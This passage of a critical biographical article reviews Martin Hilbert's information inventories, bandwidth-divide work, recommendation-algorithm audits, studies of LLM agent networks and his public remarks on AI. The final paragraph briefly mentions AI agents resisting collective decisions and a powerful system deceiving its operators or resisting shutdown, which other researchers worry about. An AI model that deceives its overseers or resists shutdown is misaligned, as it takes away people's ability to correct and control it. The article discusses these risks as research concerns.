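Hilbert's own publications show that the broader claim is wrong. In the encyclopedia entry *Information Quantity*, Hilbert (2017) traces the question back to the Library of Alexandria, whose organiser had to report how many thousand books it held. Economists returned to the question in the 1960s, at first by measuring the information industries in dollars. Japan's ministry of posts began a census of information flows in the 1970s, and the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published similar work on the United States and Japan in 1983, also in *Science*.

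There were also worldwide estimates. Lesk (1997), in *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, suggested guessing the world's computer storage from the size of the largest single installation, assuming that installation sizes follow a known statistical curve. Peter Lyman, Hal Varian and colleagues at Berkeley published inventories in 2000 and 2003.

Hilbert (2015), in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories*, sorts this work into eight families. The table shows five of them.

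| Inventory | What it counts | Unit | Place | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's ministry; Pool | Information supplied and consumed | Words | Japan, US | 1960–1977 |
| Lyman and Varian | New, unique information | Bits | US, extrapolated to the world | Reports in 2000 and 2003 |
| Bohn and Short | Information consumed | Bits, words, hours | US | Reports from 2009 |
| IDC, a market research firm | Data created, captured and copied | Bits | World | Reports from 2007 |
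| Hilbert and López | Storage, communication, computing | Optimally compressed bits, MIPS | World | 1986–2007 |

Pool's series covers 17 years, so even the description "first time-series study" is too broad. According to Hilbert, Pool converted media into words and left out pictures and music. Pool still found that the supply of information was growing faster than consumption, and later studies confirmed this.

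Lyman and Varian estimated that the world produced two to three exabytes of new information in 1999, counting each original once. For 2000, Hilbert and López estimated 54 exabytes of storage and 1,150 of communication. Television explains most of the difference. Lyman and Varian estimated that the world's stations made 0.069 exabytes of original programmes in 2002. Hilbert and López counted everything that 1.6 billion television sets displayed in 2000, and got 1,113 exabytes, about 16,000 times as much. Both figures could be right, since the first covers programmes made and the second covers programmes received.

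IDC's estimate for 2007 was 281 exabytes, close to Hilbert and López's 295. The match may be a coincidence, because IDC included e-mails and text messages in transit and didn't adjust for compression.

Hilbert and López's 2011 study was new in combining worldwide coverage of analogue and digital storage, communication and computing with a unit that stays comparable over two decades. It also tracked about twice as many technologies as earlier inventories. None of the earlier work in Hilbert's review does all of this, though he wrote the review himself. By 2014 he was more modest and told Muehlhauser that "very few pioneering studies" had come before.

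### The bandwidth divide

The same method changed Hilbert's view of the digital divide. The usual count of subscriptions suggested that the divide had nearly closed, since the world had 6.8 billion mobile phone subscriptions for 7 billion people in 2014. Subscriptions were a good measure in 1986, when every one was a fixed telephone line with the same capacity. By 2014, fixed broadband made up less than 9% of subscriptions but provided 57% of the world's bandwidth.

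*The bad news is that the digital access divide is here to stay* (Hilbert, 2016) estimates the installed bandwidth of 172 countries from 1986 to 2014. Hilbert multiplied the number of subscriptions of each type by their speed and converted the result into optimally compressed kilobits per second (kbps). For broadband, he used speed tests that users ran on their own connections. The table compares the average person in a high-income country with the average person elsewhere.

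| Year | Ratio | Difference per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 to 1 | 45 kbps |
| 2007 | 18 to 1 | almost 900 kbps |
| 2014 | 6 to 1 | over 15,000 kbps |

Hilbert attributes this to rich countries getting each new technology first. The ratio rose while they were adopting broadband, then fell as broadband spread. The next technology could start the process again, so he calls the divide a moving target. He also found that subscriptions follow population while bandwidth follows income. In 2013 high-income countries had 29% of the world's subscriptions but 58% of its bandwidth.

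The ratio supports the idea that the digital divide is a moving target, but the claim that it is "here to stay" is a forecast, and 2014 was the most equal point in the series. Hilbert stresses that the difference in kilobits kept growing, but that is almost inevitable when everyone's bandwidth is multiplying. The 2014 figures imply that people outside the rich countries had about 3,000 kbps each, about 60 times what people in rich countries had in 2000.

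Hilbert also reports that three countries held half of the world's bandwidth in 2014, and that China had overtaken the United States in 2011. The Gini coefficient for inequality between countries' total bandwidth (0 is perfect equality, 1 the maximum) stayed between 0.866 and 0.899 from 1986 to 2014. This measure treats China and Tonga as equal units, so it would be high even if everyone on Earth had the same connection. When Hilbert modelled individual users instead, he found that inequality fell clearly between 2009 and 2014. He acknowledges that this result rests on rough assumptions about who owns which devices, but it comes closer to measuring who has access.

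### The 2014 interview and later updates

Muehlhauser's institute had used the *Science* figures in its own work on how the world's computing power is distributed, and he asked Hilbert which trends were exponential. Hilbert answered that all of them "roughly" were. He said that the technology improves exponentially, while its spread through the population follows an S-shaped curve that starts fast and levels off. Better technology had added two to six times as much capacity as extra devices had.

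The growth of text in two-way channels also surprised Hilbert. Text made up 0.3% of the information in these channels in 1986, when they carried mostly phone calls, and almost 30% in 2007. This was a bigger change for these channels than the growth of video, which people tend to associate with the digital age.

Hilbert acknowledged that counting computing in MIPS missed the progress in algorithms, which he and López hadn't had the resources to correct for. The inventory was "a two person effort", driven by curiosity, and they didn't have the means to keep it going. He wanted the UN's statisticians to take over and measure information continuously. He answered the objection that counting bits doesn't measure quality by saying that quantity has to be measured first, because otherwise researchers can't tell the effect of better information from the effect of more.

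Hilbert was more hopeful about information overload. Computing power was growing faster than storage and communication, so he expected people to be able to use it to make sense of all the information. But he also estimated that people left more than 90% of their general-purpose computing power unused, so a lack of computing power can't have been the main obstacle.

Hilbert has since updated parts of the inventory. The 2012 article raised the storage figure for 2007 from 295 to 309 exabytes. *Methodological and Statistical Background on a 2014 Update* (Hilbert, 2015) extended the telecommunication series, and he also updated storage to 2014. *Digital Data Divide Database* (Hilbert, 2020) extended the telecommunication series to 2017 for 168 countries. The data are public, and the UN Development Programme used them in its 2019 *Human Development Report*. Hilbert's list of updates includes none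 for computing, the fastest-growing series, so those figures end in 2007.

The 2012 article mistakenly gives its figure for 2000, 1.15 zettabytes (1,150 exabytes), as the total communicated in 2007. Elsewhere it gives 1.9 zettabytes for broadcasting alone in 2007, in line with the *Science* paper. Hilbert repeated the mistake in his 2015 review, where he wrote that Americans consumed more than three times the 1.15-zettabyte total in 2008. Using the correct total, they consumed slightly less than twice as much.

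## Studies of algorithms and public statements on AI

At Davis, Hilbert's research moved from how much information people receive to how software selects it for them. A recommendation algorithm chooses which video, post or search result a user sees next, usually based on what that user has watched or clicked before. Companies keep these algorithms secret, so researchers often study them from outside. In an algorithm audit, they give the software a known input, such as an account that has watched only conservative videos, and record what it recommends.

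Hilbert's CV lists related work from 2018 on, much of it using information theory. In two articles from 2020, he and David Darmon linked automated trading to growing uncertainty in markets and linked bots to less predictable online communication.

### The YouTube experiment

*Do Search Algorithms Endanger Democracy?* (2020), by Jaeho Cho, Saifuddin Ahmed, Hilbert, Billy Liu and Jonathan Luu, describes a laboratory experiment with YouTube's real algorithm. The team used a program to create different search and watch histories, then showed participants the political videos that YouTube recommended. Videos based on participants' own search preferences aligned their political emotions more closely with their ideology and increased affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other political side.

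In a much larger 2025 study, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu, Yasemin Savas and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos and made the recommendations either balanced or slanted. Participants chose what to watch next. Even heavily slanted recommendations barely changed their views on policy.

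The 2020 experiment measured emotions and the 2025 one mainly measured opinions, so both results could be right. But the newer study provides stronger evidence on the broad question in the older paper's title, because it involved far more people in a more natural setting. Both studies covered only short exposure, so they can't show the effects of years of recommendations.

### How many recommendations are "bad"?

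In *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2024) combined 151 audits from 33 studies, nearly all from 2018 to 2023. More than half of the audits were of YouTube. The seven authors, five of them at Davis, met weekly to classify the results as "good", "bad" or neutral. "Bad" results were potentially harmful ones, such as conspiracy theories, videos unsafe for children or discrimination in job searches.

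In the average audit, 10.1% of recommendations were bad. Leaving out three extreme results lowers this to 8.9%. One of the three was an early study of YouTube Kids, in which 95% of recommendations were unsafe when the starting video was unsuitable for children. The median was 5.9%. In the 62 audits that also counted good recommendations, an average of 24% were good.

The title makes the result sound more general than it is. The figure is an average across audits and doesn't weight them by how many people see each kind of recommendation. Many of the researchers had also deliberately looked for problematic content, for example by searching for "flat earth". Hilbert and colleagues acknowledge that this probably raises the estimate, so the rate for an ordinary user is likely to be lower.

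They also found no significant difference between platforms or between types of risk, and concluded that recommendation algorithms can be treated as one class of product. This is weak support for that conclusion, because Twitter, Facebook and TikTok had only 13 to 15 audits each, enough to detect only large differences. The averages ranged from 7.6% for Twitter to 13% for search engines.

The meta-analysis also tests the "rabbit hole" idea, that one bad video leads to more of the same.

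| Starting point | Bad recommendations | Good recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad content | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Good content | 9.5% | 37.5% |
| Good content, without one study of children's channels | 3.3% | – |

Good content clearly leads to more good content. The evidence for a downward spiral depends on leaving out four audits, all from one study that started at children's channels on ordinary YouTube and followed autoplay to videos for adults. Hilbert and his co-authors argue that these channels were a poor example of a "good" starting point. But parents might care most about this case, and the paper suggests that children may be at particular risk.

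Hilbert and his co-authors compare the overall rate to food safety. US regulators accept defects such as mold or insects in about 7% of food samples, and a public agency checks for them. They therefore call for a similar agency for algorithms. They argue that it wouldn't need to see the code, just as health authorities can study what a soft drink does to people without knowing the recipe. This is a good answer to the common objection that algorithms are too opaque to regulate. The comparison of percentages is much less useful, because a moldy sample and a misleading video have little in common. The researchers count risky recommendations and make no claim about how many harm anyone.

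### Minors, platforms and the law centre

Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025), in *#BigTech @Minors*, studied children who give a false age when they open an account. They audited YouTube, Instagram and TikTok with accounts that behaved like users of different ages, and the recommendations had already changed after one session. Accounts that behaved like 8-year-olds received almost seven times as much child-directed content as those that behaved like 16-year-olds. Accounts that behaved like struggling teenagers received over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than accounts that behaved like their peers.

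US law requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13, but this applies to a service for general audiences only if it has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. Hilbert and colleagues argue that the quick adjustment shows the companies know enough to act. But the audit is better evidence that platforms could detect young children than that they already do, because an algorithm can recommend cartoons to someone who watches cartoons without estimating their age, and an adult with the same habits might get the same videos.

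The result for struggling teenagers is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on age detection. If a company's software shows more distressing videos to users who already seem distressed, the company has a reason to change the software, whatever it knows about those users. But the ratios alone don't show how common such videos were.

Mosnar and colleagues reported in 2025 that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that the audits' findings stayed valid only briefly. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok profiles minors for advertising, cites their work.

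Hilbert has a professional interest in this subject. Since 2022, he has advised the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that sues the companies he studies. In a June 2022 case, the firm accused Meta of designing Instagram to addict young users and of leading one girl into years of harm.

The meta-analysis is close to the firm's legal arguments. It weighs risk against utility, as US courts often do when they decide whether a product's design is defective. It reports no correlation between an algorithm's good and bad recommendations, and interprets this as a sign that companies could reduce the risk without losing the benefits, which plaintiffs in such cases often have to show. The paper also cites the law centre and an article by its founder, Matthew Bergman. The authors' version has statements on each author's contribution and on the use of AI tools, but none on competing interests,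 though the journal's version may have one.

The abstract of *#BigTech @Minors* doesn't mention the law centre either, but journals usually print disclosures at the end of an article. None of this makes the results wrong, and the meta-analysis includes findings that help the companies, such as the larger share of good recommendations. But Hilbert's role matters where the paper goes beyond its measurements to make claims about what companies "know".

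### Networks of AI agents

Hilbert's newest research, led by his doctoral student Aliakbar (Ali) Mehdizadeh, is about AI systems that interact with each other. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked language models to build a social network one member at a time. Homophily is the tendency to connect with people like oneself.

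The network starts with four members, all linked to each other. A language model then plays a newcomer with one trait, such as "liberal" or "female". It sees the trait and number of connections of 50 random members, or of every member while the network is still small, and picks three to connect with. This repeats until the network has 350 members. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert collected more than a million decisions from four models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout.

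When the models were given only the number of connections, they mostly chose the most popular members. This favours popular members even more than the standard theory of "preferential attachment", in which they are only more likely to gain links. When the models were also given a trait, they tended to choose members who shared it. Politics split the networks most, and gender and education split them least. GPT-4o Mini separated the groups almost completely on nearly every trait, and Gemini separated them least.

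Newcomers without a college degree also chose graduates more often than graduates chose them, and men chose women more often than women chose men. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert interpret the second pattern as women attracting men. On average, however, about 45% of links went from women to women and 25% from men to men. If half the newcomers were women, men chose both sexes about equally and women chose other women nine times out of ten, which would suggest that the imbalance comes from how the models play women.

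The simple design makes the results clear but limits what they can show about real groups of agents. The agents have no memory, never talk and can't refuse a link. A model answers the same kind of multiple-choice question thousands of times, based only on popularity and one trait. Beginning a prompt with the newcomer's politics also implies that politics should matter. The four models were small or inexpensive, and the companies have since released several newer generations.

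In *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, a November 2025 summary on his website, Hilbert writes that Gemini built the "most fragmented" networks. But in the paper it summarizes, Gemini's networks were generally the most compact and the least divided by trait. A 2026 paper by other researchers, *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, cites the study.

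In a second study, *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) placed agents in a fixed network and gave each a "yes" or "no" opinion on a question, such as whether it valued promoting green energy. One agent at a time then learned what share of its neighbours disagreed and answered again. In the simplest classical model of this process, an agent changes its mind when more than half of its neighbours disagree. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when over 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o Mini changed its answer even when a minority did.

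Agents that had said "yes" were hardest to move on questions about values and easiest on questions about attitudes, while the order was reversed for agents that had said "no". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call this a "dual cognitive hierarchy" and report that it held across topics and ways of framing the question. A simpler explanation may be that companies train chatbots to express socially approved values, so a model told that it had rejected one may need little pressure to return to its usual answer.

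The agents saw only percentages, not arguments, so the study measures conformity more than persuasion. The paper does not claim that people behave this way. The practical lesson for anyone who has several agents check each other's work is that the group may agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer, and that swapping one model for another can change the outcome.

### The Cambridge Analytica warning

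According to his biography, Hilbert warned about Cambridge Analytica a year before the scandal. The British political consultancy worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

On 19 January 2017, the Chilean magazine *The Clinic* published a long interview with Hilbert by Daniel Hopenhayn. In the headline, Hilbert says that Obama and Trump used big data "para lavar cerebros" (to brainwash people). Because he included Obama, his warning applied to modern campaigns in general as well as to Trump's consultants.

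But others had raised the alarm before him. *The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data, collected without most users' knowledge, for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. In December 2016, a few weeks before the interview, the Swiss magazine *Das Magazin* published a widely shared article about the firm's work for Trump. Hilbert deserves credit for bringing the subject to a large Spanish-speaking audience early, and the biography's "alerted" is fair if it means that.

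Claims that Cambridge Analytica brainwashed voters went further than the evidence. The UK's data protection regulator, which closed its investigation in 2020, found that the firm had mostly used common methods and that some people inside it doubted how well its predictions worked. The regulator was investigating the misuse of data and didn't try to count changed votes, but no public inquiry has shown that the firm changed the result of an election.

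The interview won a Chilean prize for best written interview in May 2018, two months after the scandal broke. Hilbert lists the prize among his own awards, although it was for Hopenhayn's journalism.

### Hopes and warnings about AI

In April 2017, Hilbert told BBC Mundo that democracy wasn't ready for the digital age and was being destroyed. In 2023, he warned that AI could be a weapon for undermining it. But he also told an Argentine newspaper in 2017 that technology isn't deterministic and that society has to shape it, which is consistent with his later call for a regulator.

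He can also be optimistic about AI. In December 2024, after a week in Chile, where he noticed more fear of AI, he told the newspaper *La Tercera* that it could help people be more human if they use it well. He also advises people to understand their own minds before using the technology.

Hilbert's advice about work is mostly to start using AI soon. Escobar Ruiz (2025), in *Ignorar la inteligencia artificial podría costar el empleo y la supervivencia profesional*, reports on a talk he gave to sugar cane specialists in Colombia. Hilbert said he had looked at US labour data and found that AI would affect every profession but could completely replace none. He expected professionals who use AI to replace those who don't within two or three years, by September 2028 at the latest. He estimated productivity gains of up to 50% in information work, especially programming.

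His main example was radiologists, who kept their jobs and saw their pay rise by 50% in the decade after experts predicted that AI would replace them. If he meant American radiologists, much of that rise was inflation, since US prices went up by about a third over the decade. The example shows that demand for a profession can grow while machines take over some of its tasks, but the same may not happen in other professions. Where demand stays flat, more productive workers could mean fewer jobs.

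Hilbert also warned companies about confidential data. He said that anyone who uploads their boss's slides to a chatbot can be sure that a competitor will learn about them. This overstates the risk, which depends on the provider's terms and settings, but his advice to pay for a secure service is sensible.

Speaking about the long term in the talk, Hilbert said that "the business of sapiens has come to an end", and that AI already has a part in 80% of stock market decisions, 99.9% of the management of the power grid and half of US marriages. These figures cover very different things. A dating app that introduces two people doesn't decide that they will marry, and automatic control of power grids is much older than modern AI. The figures support the claim that software is involved in much of life, but they are little evidence of how much control people have given up.

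In November 2025, the magazine of UC Davis' College of Letters and Science reported that Hilbert sees ChatGPT as a descendant of mass communication such as the Super Bowl ad, with risks similar to those of social media. Unlike an ad, a chatbot can adapt its message to each person. In an interview that month about AI's influence on what people think and how children behave, he called AI the social fabric we live in. His website also includes a March 2026 article from *The Christian Science Monitor* whose reporter let ChatGPT make everyday decisions. Experts were concerned about how readily it made them.

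Hilbert has briefly discussed loss of control over AI, mostly as something that could happen gradually. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert write that people need to understand how machines interact in order to keep the ability to "predict and steer" them. In *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, Hilbert adds that networks of agents might resist collective decisions in unexpected situations. He also asks what it means to align AI with human values when agents influence each other's values. Other researchers worry more about a single powerful system that deceives its operators or resists being shut down, which Hilbert's agent studies don't test for.
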